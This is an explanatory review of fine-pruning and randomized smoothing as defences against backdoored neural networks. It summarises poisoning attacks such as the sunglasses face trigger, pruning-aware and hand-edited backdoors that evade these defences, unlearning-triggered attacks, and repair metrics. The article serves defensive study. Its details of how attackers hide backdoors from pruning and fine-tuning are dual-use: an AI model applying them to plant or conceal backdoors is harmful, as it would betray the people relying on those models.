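# Fine-pruning and randomized smoothing as defences against backdoors in neural networks

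## Backdoored models and what a repair has to achieve

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour of a trained neural network that appears only when the input carries a trigger, a pattern or property that an attacker chose beforehand. On all other inputs the network works as its owner expects. One defence, fine-pruning, removes the units that ordinary inputs hardly activate, then briefly trains the rest on data the defender trusts. Another, randomized smoothing, replaces a single prediction with a vote over many randomly disturbed copies of the input, the training data, or both. Under certain conditions, it can be proved that a small trigger cannot change the result of this vote. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 published defences, dates the first backdoor attacks on deep networks to 2017 and the first countermeasures, including fine-pruning, to 2018.

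### The sunglasses

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, planted a backdoor in DeepID, a face-recognition network. Their dataset contained around 600,000 video frames of 1,283 people. They pasted a picture of purple sunglasses onto 57 face images, labelled each image as the same chosen person (the target) and added these poisoned examples to the training data. They then trained the network in the ordinary way. The trained network assigned about 90 per cent of faces wearing those sunglasses to the target, whoever the wearer was. That figure counts only predictions made with more than 85 per cent confidence.

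Ordinary testing would not have revealed the backdoor. On faces without the sunglasses, the poisoned networks were right 97.5 to 98.0 per cent of the time, compared with 97.83 per cent for a network trained without poisoned examples. Other glasses never set off the backdoor. The researchers also tried a fainter version of the attack, blending the glasses into the training images at 20 per cent strength. A filter that discards the 5 per cent of training images farthest from the average image caught none of the poisoned ones. The attacker knew neither the network's design nor the rest of the training data, so one dishonest member of a data-collection team could have carried out the attack.

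In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) reproduced the face-recognition attack, in which the trigger is a pair of purple sunglasses, using poisoned images of 180 people. The attack succeeded 100 per cent of the time, and the network was 97.8 per cent accurate on clean faces. In their illustration, the network identifies the actor Mark Wahlberg as the actress A. J. Cook when he is shown in the sunglasses. They also reproduced two other attacks, one triggered by a noise pattern in a recording of a spoken digit and the other by a Post-it note on a traffic sign. Other attackers spread a faint pattern over the whole image, warp it slightly, or compute a different trigger for each image. This variety matters for a defence that comes with a proof, because the proof covers only triggers below a certain size and may not cover one as large as the sunglasses.

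### Neurons, pruning, fine-tuning and voting

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes the numbers from the layer before, forms weighted sums of them, adds a constant (the bias) and passes the results through a simple non-linear function:

$$a_i = \phi_i(w_i a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

Here $a_{i-1}$ is the output of the previous layer, $w_i$ the weights, $b_i$ the biases and $\phi_i$ the non-linear function. Each unit of a layer is a neuron, and its output is its activation. A common choice for $\phi_i$, the ReLU, turns every negative sum into zero, so a neuron can output zero on some inputs and a positive value on others. In the convolutional networks used for images, "neuron" here means one output channel, which is produced by sliding a small filter over the image to detect a particular pattern. A neuron is dormant if its average activation on clean inputs is at or near zero.

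Pruning removes neurons or individual weights, usually by setting them to zero. Liu and colleagues found that certain neurons in the last convolutional layer of their face recogniser were dormant on ordinary faces but active on faces with the sunglasses, which makes pruning a plausible remedy. If the backdoor depends on neurons that clean inputs do not use, a defender can delete those neurons and lose little accuracy on clean inputs. An attacker who expects this can train the network to use the same neurons for the backdoor and for clean inputs.

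Fine-tuning briefly continues training from the existing weights, usually changing them in small steps. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned AlexNet, an image network from 2012, in under an hour, whereas training it from scratch can take more than six days. On its own, fine-tuning on clean inputs does not adjust dormant backdoor neurons, because the training algorithm changes only neurons that some training input activates, and clean inputs do not activate these. Fine-pruning therefore prunes the network before fine-tuning it.

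Randomized smoothing makes, say, a thousand copies of a photograph, adds fresh random noise to the pixels of each, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common name. If the trigger changes the photograph only slightly compared with the noise, the noisy copies with and without the trigger are statistically much alike, so the two votes come out nearly the same. For a trigger as large as a pair of sunglasses, noise strong enough to hide it would also hide much of the face.

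A defender can apply the same idea to the training data by adding noise to the whole training set, training a network on it, repeating this many times with new noise, and taking a vote among the resulting networks. *RAB* (2020) takes this approach and guarantees that the vote matches the one clean training data would have produced, provided the attacker's changes were small enough. Because the procedure trains new networks, it does not repair one that somebody else has already trained.

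### What the defender holds

Which of these remedies a defender can use depends on how the backdoor got in. The survey *Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) sorts the cases by whether the defender used a third party's dataset, training service or finished model.

Defenders are in the easiest position when they have collected suspect training data from the internet or from contributors but have not yet trained on it. They own all the data, choose the network and the training procedure, and have the computers to run it. *SCR* (2026), a method for finding poisoned images, assumes a defender in this position who does not know whether any of the data is poisoned, how much, or what the type of attack, trigger and target are. The defender also has a small set of labelled examples known to be clean. *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) makes the same assumption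 and gives ten examples per class as a typical size.

In the outsourced-training setting that Liu and colleagues describe, a user sends training data and a network design to a cloud service and gets weights back. The service may add poisoned examples, alter the training procedure or set weights by hand. Li and colleagues point out that it cannot change the design, because the user would notice. The user still has clean data, often plenty of it, including a validation set that the trainer never received, but lacks the computing power to train the network. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) describes a victim in the same position. Retraining from scratch on the clean data would remove the backdoor, but this user cannot do that. Checking the delivered network against an agreed accuracy threshold does not rule out a backdoor, since a competent attacker makes sure that the network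 passes.

A defender who downloads finished weights has no access to the training data or the model's history, and has to get any clean examples from somewhere else. This situation is common. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024) cites an industry survey in which 48.1 per cent of participants used third-party weights. In the paper's own tests of repair methods, the defender has the weights and 2, 10 or 100 clean images per class. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) applies the same setting to language models, except that the defender also knows what kind of misbehaviour the attacker wants, such as complying with harmful requests. If the supplier offers only an interface for sending inputs and receiving answers, the defender doesn't have the weights either, and can alter the inputs before they reach the model but not the model itself.

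The defender does not know the trigger in any of these cases. Li and colleagues add that a defence designed for a defender in a weak position also works for one in a stronger position, so a repair that needs only weights and a little clean data is useful to nearly everybody, which may partly explain its popularity. Abad and colleagues found that nearly 60 per cent of the defences they reviewed act on a finished model, and 33 per cent during training. They consider this imbalance a mistake because only a minority of the research addresses the stages at which a defender could still prevent the backdoor. They also object to methods that require clean examples from the original training set, which someone who downloads a model from a public repository will rarely have. It is more realistic to require similar examples from another source, but the defender then has to be sure that those are clean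 too, because fine-tuning on poisoned examples would train the model on the backdoor again.

### Measuring a repair

Three numbers describe how well a repair worked. Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. Recovered accuracy, which many papers call robust accuracy, is the share of triggered inputs that the repaired model assigns to their true class. When the attacker has a single target class, Dunnett and colleagues exclude inputs that belong to that class from the ASR, and so does *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025). Otherwise, if the trigger were a pair of sunglasses, a correctly classified photograph of the target person wearing them would count as a successful attack.

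A repaired model can have a low ASR and still have a low recovered accuracy. Suppose the face recogniser is tested on 1,000 photographs of people other than the target, all wearing the trigger sunglasses. Before the repair, it classified every photograph as the target, so ASR was 100 per cent and recovered accuracy was zero. After the repair, it classifies none of them as the target, but it identifies the right person in only 300 and some third person in the other 700. ASR is now zero, and recovered accuracy is 30 per cent.

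| | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 98% | 97% |
| ASR | 1,000 / 1,000 = 100% | 0 / 1,000 = 0% |
| Recovered accuracy | 0 / 1,000 = 0% | 300 / 1,000 = 30% |

After the repair, the sunglasses no longer let the attacker pass for the target, but they still hide the attacker's own identity well. The first two rows don't show this, so on their own they make the repair look almost perfect.

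Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) note in *BackdoorBench*, a large comparison of attacks and defences, that ASR and recovered accuracy can add up to at most 1. The gap between their sum and 1 is the share of triggered inputs classified as neither their true class nor the attacker's target, which is 70 per cent in the example. Across the four image datasets in the comparison, this gap grew with the number of classes, from CIFAR-10 with 10 classes to Tiny ImageNet with 200. Part of the gap is ordinary error. The same type of network, trained without a backdoor, classifies about 94 per cent of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly but only 58 per cent of clean Tiny ImageNet images, so it would get many triggered images wrong anyway. Poor clean accuracy cannot explain the whole gap, however, because the gap was also wider on a set of German traffic signs with 43 classes than on CIFAR-10, and a network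 without a backdoor classifies 98 per cent of those signs correctly.

Dunnett and colleagues correct for such differences by dividing by the clean accuracy before the repair:

$$\text{recovery shortfall} = \frac{\text{clean accuracy before} - \text{recovered accuracy after}}{\text{clean accuracy before}}$$

The ideal shortfall is zero. In the example, the shortfall is (98 − 30) / 98, or about 0.69, while the corresponding loss of clean accuracy is (98 − 97) / 98, or about 0.01. This measure is slightly too strict when the trigger hides part of the object, because a network without a backdoor would also misclassify some faces behind dark glasses. That network's accuracy on the same photographs would be a fairer standard.

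The example resembles results from real repair methods. Dunnett and colleagues ran 16 repair methods against eight attacks, over 120,000 experiments in all. The two methods that lowered ASR most reliably, both elaborate forms of fine-tuning, still recovered the true classes poorly. Much of the literature would not show such a result. Abad and colleagues found that about 65 per cent of the defences published at AI conferences report ASR, but only 48 per cent report clean accuracy. At security conferences, the figures are 80 and 39 per cent. They do not list recovered accuracy among the common measures.

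Some attackers have no particular target and only want the network to be wrong. The Post-it attack on traffic signs is of this kind. Liu and colleagues use a separate formula for it:

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{untargeted}} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy on triggered inputs}}{\text{accuracy on clean inputs}}$$

Dividing by clean accuracy keeps the network's ordinary mistakes from counting as the attacker's successes. The backdoored sign detector had a clean accuracy of 85 per cent and an ASR of 99.2 per cent, so it read fewer than 1 in 100 signs with a Post-it correctly. After fine-pruning, its clean accuracy was 87 per cent and its ASR was 29 per cent, so it read about 62 per cent of those signs correctly. This version of ASR therefore reflects poor recovery on signs with the trigger, which the targeted version can miss. However, it can miss damage to the whole network. If a clumsy repair left accuracy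 at 40 per cent with and without the trigger, the formula would give an ASR of zero.

Smoothing adds another measure, certified accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that the vote classifies correctly and for which the proof covers a trigger of the assumed size. *RAB* tests only on triggered inputs that fool an undefended network, so that network's recovered accuracy is zero by construction, and its figures are not directly comparable with recovered accuracy over all triggered inputs.

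Measuring ASR and recovered accuracy requires triggered inputs, which a researcher who planted the backdoor can produce at will. A defender who does not know the trigger can measure only clean accuracy, which a good backdoor does not affect. Even when ASR can be measured, a value of zero on the original trigger does not rule out reactivation, the return of the backdoor after further training or under a modified trigger.

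### What each method requires

Neither fine-pruning nor smoothing requires knowing the trigger, but their other requirements differ considerably. Smoothing at test time requires the least, but it leaves the backdoor in the weights. Most smoothing certificates also assume that the network was trained on noisy data, so someone who downloads an ordinary network can take a majority vote over noisy copies of an input but is unlikely to get a useful guarantee.

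| Method | What the defender must have | Main cost | Effect on an existing network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning | The weights and a set of clean examples | Running the clean examples through the network, then a short training run | Edits it |
| Smoothing over training data | The training data, suspect or not, and control of training | Many training runs | None; new networks replace it |
| Smoothing at test time | Permission to query the network repeatedly | Many queries for each prediction | None; the vote goes on top of it |

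## Fine-pruning step by step

Fine-pruning relies on the observation that a network that learns a backdoor on top of its ordinary task must have had spare neurons. Gu and colleagues, who devised the Post-it attack on traffic signs, had already found backdoor neurons that stay dormant on clean inputs, and Liu and colleagues found them in their speech network and in the face recogniser.

### The procedure

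The defender needs the weights and a validation set of clean, correctly labelled inputs, and proceeds as follows.

1. Run every validation input through the network and record the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer.
2. Sort these neurons from the lowest average to the highest.
3. Prune the neuron at the bottom of the list and measure the accuracy of the remaining network on the validation set.
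4. Repeat step 3, moving up the list, until accuracy has fallen by more than a set amount. Liu and colleagues allowed 4 percentage points in their pruning tests.
5. Fine-tune the pruned network on clean data.

The score in step 1 is a plain average. For neuron $c$ and validation set $D$ it is

$$s_c = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} a_c(x)$$

where $a_c(x)$ is the neuron's activation on input $x$. Labels play no part in this score. The defender needs them only to measure accuracy and to fine-tune.

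Liu and colleagues pruned only the last convolutional layer of each network. This was the third convolutional layer in DeepID, which recognises faces, and the fifth in both AlexNet, which they used for spoken digits, and Faster R-CNN, an object detector they used for traffic signs. They chose the last convolutional layer because later layers encode the features from earlier layers more sparsely, so removing a neuron there changes the network's behaviour more.

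An example with invented figures shows what the defender can and cannot learn from the ranking. Suppose the last convolutional layer of a face recogniser has five neurons.

| Neuron | Average activation on clean faces | Average activation on faces with the sunglasses | Effect of pruning it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00 | 0.00 | None |
| B | 0.00 | 0.00 | None |
| C | 0.01 | 2.40 | ASR falls |
| D | 0.60 | 0.55 | Clean accuracy falls |
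| E | 1.30 | 1.20 | Clean accuracy falls further |

The defender has no photographs with the trigger, so they have only the averages for clean faces. The backdoor neuron C looks almost the same there as A and B, which do nothing. Because the defender can't pick out C, they have to prune all three, and they stop when pruning D lowers accuracy.

### Three phases of pruning

A researcher who does have triggered inputs can plot clean accuracy and ASR against the fraction of neurons pruned. Liu and colleagues found that pruning goes through roughly three phases. The first neurons pruned respond to neither clean nor triggered inputs, so both measures stay flat. The next neurons respond to the trigger but not to clean inputs, so ASR falls while clean accuracy holds. Finally, the defender reaches neurons that respond to clean inputs, clean accuracy drops, and the defender stops pruning.

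ASR fell sharply, but only after 68 to 82 per cent of the layer's neurons had been pruned, depending on the network. Clean accuracy was still close to its original level at that point. In a layer with 256 channels, such as AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the range would be about 174 to 210 channels. A defender who stopped halfway would have achieved very little. Defenders can't see ASR or tell from the validation set that it has dropped, so they use the accuracy threshold instead. This works as long as the backdoor neurons rank below the ones that clean inputs need, because the backdoor neurons are then pruned before accuracy starts to fall.

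Pruning with the 4-point limit, before any fine-tuning, cut ASR from 99 to 0 per cent on faces, from 77 to 13 per cent on speech and from 98 to 35 per cent on traffic signs. The traffic-sign figures are for untargeted ASR.

### Why fine-tuning alone can fail

Fine-tuning on clean inputs leaves dormant neurons unchanged because of how gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, updates weights. For each weight, gradient descent computes how a small change would affect the loss $L$, a measure of the network's error on the training inputs, and moves the weight in the direction that lowers the loss.

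Take one ReLU neuron with weighted sum $z$ and activation $a = \max(0, z)$. Let $w$ be the weight on one of its incoming signals $u$, and $v$ the weight through which it contributes to a sum $s$ in the next layer. Then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial a}\,[z > 0]\,u, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial v} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial s}\,a$$

where $[z > 0]$ equals 1 if the sum is positive and 0 otherwise. When the neuron is silent, both expressions are zero. If it is silent on every clean input, fine-tuning on clean inputs changes neither the weights that make it respond to the sunglasses nor the weights that turn its response into a vote for the target person.

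Strictly, this holds only for a neuron that no clean input activates. A neuron with a low average may still respond to a few clean faces, and fine-tuning also changes earlier layers, which alters the neuron's inputs. So a backdoor can survive fine-tuning, but it need not. In the face experiment, fine-tuning alone reduced ASR from 100 per cent to 0.

### An attacker who expects pruning

Liu and colleagues then designed the pruning-aware attack, which places the backdoor on neurons that clean inputs also activate.

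Sharing is possible because a ReLU neuron's output can be any positive number when it is active. One neuron can therefore respond moderately to an ordinary face and strongly to a face with the sunglasses, and later layers can act on the difference. A backdoor could also work by silencing neurons that clean inputs normally activate. The remaining neurons are inactive on both clean and triggered inputs. They act as decoys because the defender prunes them first, and removing them does not harm the backdoor.

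In the face network prepared this way, about 84 per cent of the neurons in the last convolutional layer were dormant on both clean and triggered faces. In the sign network, the same 3 per cent of neurons were active on clean and triggered inputs, and in the speech network the same 15 per cent were. Without pruning, the face and speech backdoors still worked about as well as before, while the sign backdoor's ASR fell from 99 to 90 per cent.

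However, pruning now failed on all three networks. In the face network, clean accuracy fell first and was already below 23 per cent by the time ASR came down. In the speech network, accuracy and ASR declined together. Reducing ASR to 13 per cent lowered accuracy by 55 points, compared with 4 points against the ordinary attack. In the sign network, accuracy fell but ASR stayed high.

Fine-pruning combines pruning with fine-tuning because an attacker can evade pruning alone. Pruning removes a backdoor on dormant neurons, but the attacker can move it onto neurons that clean inputs activate. Those neurons have non-zero gradients, so fine-tuning on clean data changes their weights and can affect the backdoor.

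The second half of that argument is weaker than the first. Pruning a backdoor neuron removes it for certain, but fine-tuning only changes its weights, and training on clean data does not penalise the backdoor. If fine-tuning removes the backdoor, it does so as a side effect of weights changing for other reasons. Fine-tuning also starts from weights the attacker chose, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they could not rule out a starting point from which training settles nearby with the backdoor intact. They suggest that adding noise to the weights before fine-tuning might help, since enough noise would amount to starting again from scratch. Later researchers have strengthened the fine-tuning step in other ways.

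### The results of 2018

The three experiments differ in size and in the attacker's goal. The face data consist of 100 images of each of 1,283 people, with 90 per cent of the images used for training. The speech data consist of 3,000 training recordings of spoken digits, plus 300 poisoned recordings, and 1,684 test recordings. The speech trigger makes the network report the next digit up, so that a spoken 3 becomes a 4. For the traffic signs, the training set also included a poisoned copy of each of the 6,889 training images, with a random wrong label.

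The table gives clean accuracy followed by ASR, both in per cent, for every combination that Liu and colleagues report.

| Task and attack | No defence | Fine-tuning only | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, ordinary attack | 97.8 / 100.0 | 97.8 / 0.0 | 97.8 / 0.0 |
| Faces, pruning-aware attack | 97.4 / 99.8 | 97.8 / 0.0 | 97.7 / 0.0 |
| Speech, ordinary attack | 99.0 / 77.0 | 99.0 / 43.5 | 98.8 / 2.0 |
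| Speech, pruning-aware attack | 98.8 / 78.0 | 98.8 / 52.0 | 98.6 / 0.0 |
| Traffic signs, ordinary attack | 84.9 / 99.1 | 85.7 / 92.1 | 87.3 / 28.8 |
| Traffic signs, pruning-aware attack | 82.0 / 89.9 | 87.2 / 41.9 | 87.4 / 36.6 |

Fine-pruning barely reduced accuracy. The largest loss was 0.2 points, on speech, under either attack. The paper's abstract gives a drop of 0.4 per cent, which doesn't match any single row of the table. Fine-pruning raised the sign detector's accuracy by 2.4 points after the ordinary attack and by 5.4 after the pruning-aware one.

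Fine-pruning left an ASR of 2 per cent or less against the two attacks with a chosen target. It worked less well on signs, where the ASR was 36.6 per cent. At that rate, the repaired detector read about 55 per cent of signs with a Post-it correctly, compared with 87 per cent of clean signs. Fine-tuning alone did far worse against the ordinary attack, leaving a detector that read only about 7 per cent of signs with a Post-it correctly. Liu and colleagues do not report recovered accuracy for faces and speech.

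Two rows don't fit the explanation neatly. On faces, fine-tuning alone did as well as fine-pruning, so that experiment provides no evidence that pruning was needed. The evidence for combining the steps comes from speech and signs. On speech under the pruning-aware attack, fine-tuning alone left ASR at 52 per cent, while fine-pruning brought it to zero. If pruning had removed only decoys, fine-tuning alone should have worked just as well. The defender may have pruned past the decoys and removed some shared neurons too, so that fine-tuning started from a network whose backdoor was already damaged. The pruning curve for this network, on which accuracy and ASR fall together, is consistent with this but doesn't prove it.

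### Choosing a defence without knowing the attack

A defender does not know which attack to expect, but an attacker may know which defence will be used. Liu and colleagues treat this as a game in which the defender's utility is clean accuracy minus ASR, and the attacker's is the negative of that. For fine-pruning against the ordinary speech attack, the defender's utility is 0.988 − 0.020 = 0.968. The other three utilities are calculated in the same way from the table above.

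| Defender's choice (speech) | Ordinary attack | Pruning-aware attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 0.990 − 0.435 = 0.555 | 0.988 − 0.520 = 0.468 |
| Fine-pruning | 0.988 − 0.020 = 0.968 | 0.986 − 0.000 = 0.986 |

Fine-pruning is better in both columns, so the defender should choose it whatever the attacker does. An attacker who knows this would pick the ordinary attack, which limits the defender to 0.968, but would gain little from either attack.

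The same calculation shows a starker difference for traffic signs. Against the ordinary attack, fine-tuning alone scores 0.857 − 0.921 = −0.064 and fine-pruning scores 0.873 − 0.288 = 0.585. Against the pruning-aware attack, the scores are 0.453 and 0.508. For faces, the two defences perform almost identically, with all four scores at 0.977 or 0.978. The utility function is a simplification because it gives a point of clean accuracy the same weight as a point of ASR, which would suit few real systems. If a border-control face recogniser rejects 1 per cent more honest travellers, that is a nuisance, but letting 1 per cent more impostors through may be much worse. In the speech example, though, the gap is so wide that most other weightings would give the same answer.

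### Cost

Pruning takes less compute than fine-tuning. To rank the neurons, the defender runs each validation input through the network once, without computing gradients. The defender needs more runs to check accuracy after each removal, but could reduce the number of runs by removing several neurons at a time.

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the networks they tested until convergence, which took a few minutes on the high-end graphics cards of the time. They point out that even on a card ten times slower, fine-tuning would take much less time than training AlexNet from scratch, which can take days.

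These were good results for 2018, but they covered only three attacks on three convolutional networks, all using ReLU. The researchers warned that they could not be sure the method would work on other designs, such as the recurrent networks then common for language.

### Are backdoor neurons really dormant?

The ranking works only if backdoor neurons activate less on clean inputs than the neurons needed to classify those inputs. The pruning-aware attack showed that an attacker can deliberately break this assumption. Later work found that it can also fail when the attacker has not tried to defeat pruning.

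Bachl, Hartl and colleagues made the most direct check in *Walling up Backdoors in Intrusion Detection Systems* (2019). Their network had five fully connected layers of 512 ReLU neurons and classified internet traffic as harmless or as an attack. They used ordinary data poisoning to plant a backdoor that made the network classify attack traffic as harmless when a field in the packet headers varied very slightly. The backdoor worked at least 99.8 per cent of the time on two public datasets, each with more than 2 million traffic records.

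They pruned neurons by average activation in all layers, in only the last layer, and in only the first layer. None of this removed the backdoor, and pruning too many neurons reduced ordinary accuracy. They then tested several explanations for the failure, but the backdoor remained each time. They ranked neurons by how often they fired instead of how strongly, and checked whether dropout, a training technique that randomly switches neurons off, was responsible. They also reversed the backdoor so that it made harmless traffic look malicious, in case the rarity of attack traffic in the data was the cause.

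Finally, Bachl and colleagues measured how closely each neuron's activation correlated with the presence of the trigger. Many of the correlations were intermediate, and those of the neurons pruned early were not unusually high. If the network had kept separate neurons for the backdoor, the correlations should have clustered near 0 and 1, and the neurons with high values should have been pruned first. They concluded that most neurons served both the backdoor and ordinary traffic. A correlation does not prove that a neuron contributes to the misclassification, but the result is hard to reconcile with a separate group of dormant backdoor neurons.

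According to the 2018 reasoning, fine-tuning should have worked on such shared neurons. But fine-tuning the whole network lowered the backdoor's success only slightly, and took more computation than training a new network. Of the many pruning strategies the researchers combined with fine-tuning, only pruning part of the first layer produced a noticeable drop after one pass through the clean data, mainly on one of the two datasets. They suspect that even this worked only because their trigger was so simple, and they do not consider fine-pruning reliable for this kind of network.

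The same group had more success with random forests, classifiers that combine the votes of many decision trees. In these, the counterpart of a dormant neuron is a leaf, the end of a branch, that no clean validation example reaches. On one dataset, removing such leaves brought the backdoor's success close to zero, and ordinary accuracy stayed well above 99 per cent with 90 per cent of the leaves gone. On the other, about 30 per cent of the triggered traffic still got through. The researchers attribute the difference to how many clean records had the same header irregularity as the trigger. There were only 7 in the first dataset but 965 in the second, where clean traffic therefore sometimes used the same branches as the backdoor. Deleting what clean data does not use can work, but only if clean and triggered inputs take separate paths.

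### Hand-edited weights

In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) considered an attacker who edits the weights of a trained network directly instead of poisoning its training data. They took hand-edited networks and networks backdoored by ordinary poisoning, and pruned the last convolutional layer of each until accuracy had fallen by 5 per cent. The table shows the remaining ASR. SVHN is a set of photographed house-number digits.

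| Data and trigger | Ordinary poisoning | Hand-edited weights |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, checkerboard | 69% | 96% |
| SVHN, random pattern | 80% | 89% |
| CIFAR-10, square | 95% | 90% |
| CIFAR-10, checkerboard | 93% | 84% |
| CIFAR-10, random pattern | 96% | 82% |
| CIFAR-10, watermark | 98% | 81% |

The hand-edited backdoors survived because the attacker had planned for both steps of the defence. In the convolutional layers, the attacker did not alter the filters that respond weakly to clean images, so pruning by activation did not target the altered ones. In the fully connected layers that follow, the altered neurons stay near zero on clean inputs, which protects them from fine-tuning for the reason given by the gradient equations. The 2018 procedure prunes only the last convolutional layer, so it never removes these neurons.

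Surprisingly, the ordinary backdoors survived better on CIFAR-10 than the hand-edited ones, though nobody had designed them to resist a defence. Hong and colleagues do not explain this. The poisoned networks were standard image classifiers with small triggers in a corner or a faint watermark, which is closer to most later research than the face and speech systems of 2018. The result suggests that fine-pruning's early success did not depend only on the attacker's naivety, and may have owed something to the particular networks and triggers. However, these figures describe the point at which accuracy was down 5 per cent, and fine-tuning would normally recover some of that loss, so they may reflect the effect of pruning more than that of the full procedure. In a separate test, five rounds of fine-tuning without pruning lowered ASR by at most about 11 points for the hand-edited networks and 16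 for the poisoned ones.

The two groups also draw opposite lessons from ordinary software. Liu and colleagues thought neural networks might be easier to clean than programs, because a network can relearn its task automatically from data, whereas a person has to rewrite suspect code by hand. Hong and colleagues think a network from an untrusted supplier is like a compiled program from one. Nobody expects a tool to find and remove every backdoor in such a program, and they see no reason to expect it for networks, where an attacker can freely alter millions of weights. They would prefer suppliers to prove that the network was trained as agreed.

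### What failure looks like on the pruning curve

When pruning works, ASR drops while clean accuracy is still flat. Pruning fails if clean accuracy drops first, if both drop together, or if ASR has not moved by the time the defender has to stop.

*Marksman Backdoor* (2022) reports tests of pruning against Marksman, an attack that can steer an input to any class the attacker chooses. ASR fell considerably less than clean accuracy at every pruning ratio, so no rule for when to stop pruning could have helped.

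In two attacks built around machine unlearning, pruning makes the attack success rate (ASR) and clean accuracy fall together. Unlearning removes the influence of particular training examples from a finished model, for instance because a person has asked a company to delete their data. *Injection, Attack and Erasure* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which the backdoor works from the start and the attacker later asks for some poisoned examples to be unlearned to erase the evidence. Before that request, the CIFAR-10 network had an ASR of about 98 per cent and a clean accuracy of 94 per cent. As the researchers pruned neurons that were inactive on clean images, both figures stayed high over a wide range of pruning and then dropped sharply at the same point.

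Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design*, use unlearning to activate a backdoor rather than remove one. The attacker contributes some examples that teach the backdoor and others that suppress it, then requests that a few of the suppressing examples be unlearned. With one unlearning method on CIFAR-10, this raised ASR from about 13 to 88 per cent, while clean accuracy fell from 93 to 83 per cent. When the researchers pruned the network before the request, ASR stayed low throughout. When they pruned it afterwards, ASR stayed high until they had removed a large share of the neurons, by which point clean accuracy had also fallen substantially. An owner who finds a low ASR when testing a repaired network on delivery therefore learns little about how it will behave after a later deletion request.

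A defender who has only clean inputs can measure the network's accuracy as neurons are pruned, but not the backdoor's success rate. The accuracy curve looks much the same whether pruning has succeeded or failed, staying flat for a long stretch and then falling. The flat stretch was especially long in the pruning-aware face network, where decoy neurons made up most of the layer. Removing four-fifths of a layer without losing accuracy shows that the layer had spare neurons, but not whether the backdoor was using them.

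### Spiking networks and the missing second step

Neurons in spiking neural networks exchange brief pulses over time instead of passing on a single number. These networks often process data from event cameras, which record changes in brightness at each pixel as they happen. *Sneaky Spikes* (2023) reports that backdoors in these networks mostly survived fine-pruning. Afterwards, ASR was 89 per cent on a dataset of hand gestures, with clean accuracy at 90 per cent, and it stayed at 100 per cent on an event-camera version of CIFAR-10. The defence worked in the simplest case, a trigger that does not move, on a set of handwritten digits. However, these figures are weak evidence about dormant neurons, because the paper describes pruning the neurons with the highest activation, whereas the 2018 method prunes those with the lowest.

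In *Temporal Poisoning* (2026), Riaño, Picek and colleagues kept the original order. Their trigger shifts the timing of events without changing how many occur at each pixel, and the poisoned examples keep their correct labels (a clean-label attack). They ranked the neurons of a late layer by average firing rate on 2,000 clean samples, pruned from the lowest upwards in steps of about 1 per cent of the layer, and stopped after losing 4 points of accuracy. They tested two network designs on each of three datasets, with three training runs per combination. ASR did not change in three of the six combinations. In the others it fell by 12, 25 and 28 points on average, but the results varied so much between runs that they attributed the two larger drops to chance.

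They explain the failure by saying that the network has to learn a clean-label trigger with the same neurons it uses for ordinary examples of the target class. This is plausible and would also fit the two unlearning attacks, which are clean-label too. But it can't be the full explanation, because mislabelled examples do not guarantee that a backdoor will use dormant neurons either. Bachl and colleagues found shared neurons after poisoning with false labels, and the ordinary poisoned networks of Hong and colleagues also survived pruning.

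Riaño and colleagues ran only the pruning stage because they expected fine-tuning to restore clean accuracy without removing a backdoor that pruning had failed to isolate. Liu and colleagues had argued the reverse, that a backdoor is vulnerable to fine-tuning because it shares neurons with clean inputs. In their own experiments on face and speech recognition, fine-tuning did remove the backdoor that remained after pruning. The published curves for *Marksman* and the two unlearning attacks do not settle the disagreement, since they too plot ASR during the pruning stage, and a pruning-aware backdoor from 2018 would have produced much the same curves. Among the later experiments, Bachl and colleagues ran the clearest test of pruning followed by fine-tuning on shared neurons, and they found the combination unreliable.

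## Choosing which neurons to prune

Activation ranking can miss a backdoor on neurons that clean inputs also activate, so researchers looked for better pruning rules. Neural Cleanse needs enough clean images to reconstruct the trigger. Adversarial Neuron Pruning and Reconstructive Neuron Pruning need about 500 clean images, and channel-Lipschitz pruning needs only the weights. All four did well in the papers that introduced them, published between 2019 and 2023, but in a broader comparison in 2025, Adversarial Neuron Pruning and Reconstructive Neuron Pruning often left the backdoor in place.

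### Trigger-activated change

A defender who had the trigger could run each clean image through the network twice, with and without it, and see which neurons change. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, call the average size of this difference the trigger-activated change. For neuron $k$ in layer $l$ it is

$$\text{TAC}_k^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \left\| F_k^{(l)}(x) - F_k^{(l)}(\delta(x)) \right\|_2$$

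where $F_k^{(l)}(x)$ is the neuron's output on the clean image $x$ and $\delta(x)$ is the same image with the trigger added. In a convolutional network this output is a grid of numbers, and the double bars measure the overall size of the difference between two grids.

In the invented face recogniser described earlier, the sunglasses raise neuron C's average activation from 0.01 to 2.40, so its trigger-activated change is at least 2.39. Neurons A and B, which could not be distinguished from C by their activation on clean inputs, have a change of zero. Trigger-activated change also identifies a backdoor neuron that is highly active on clean inputs, because it compares the neuron's activation on the same image with and without the trigger.

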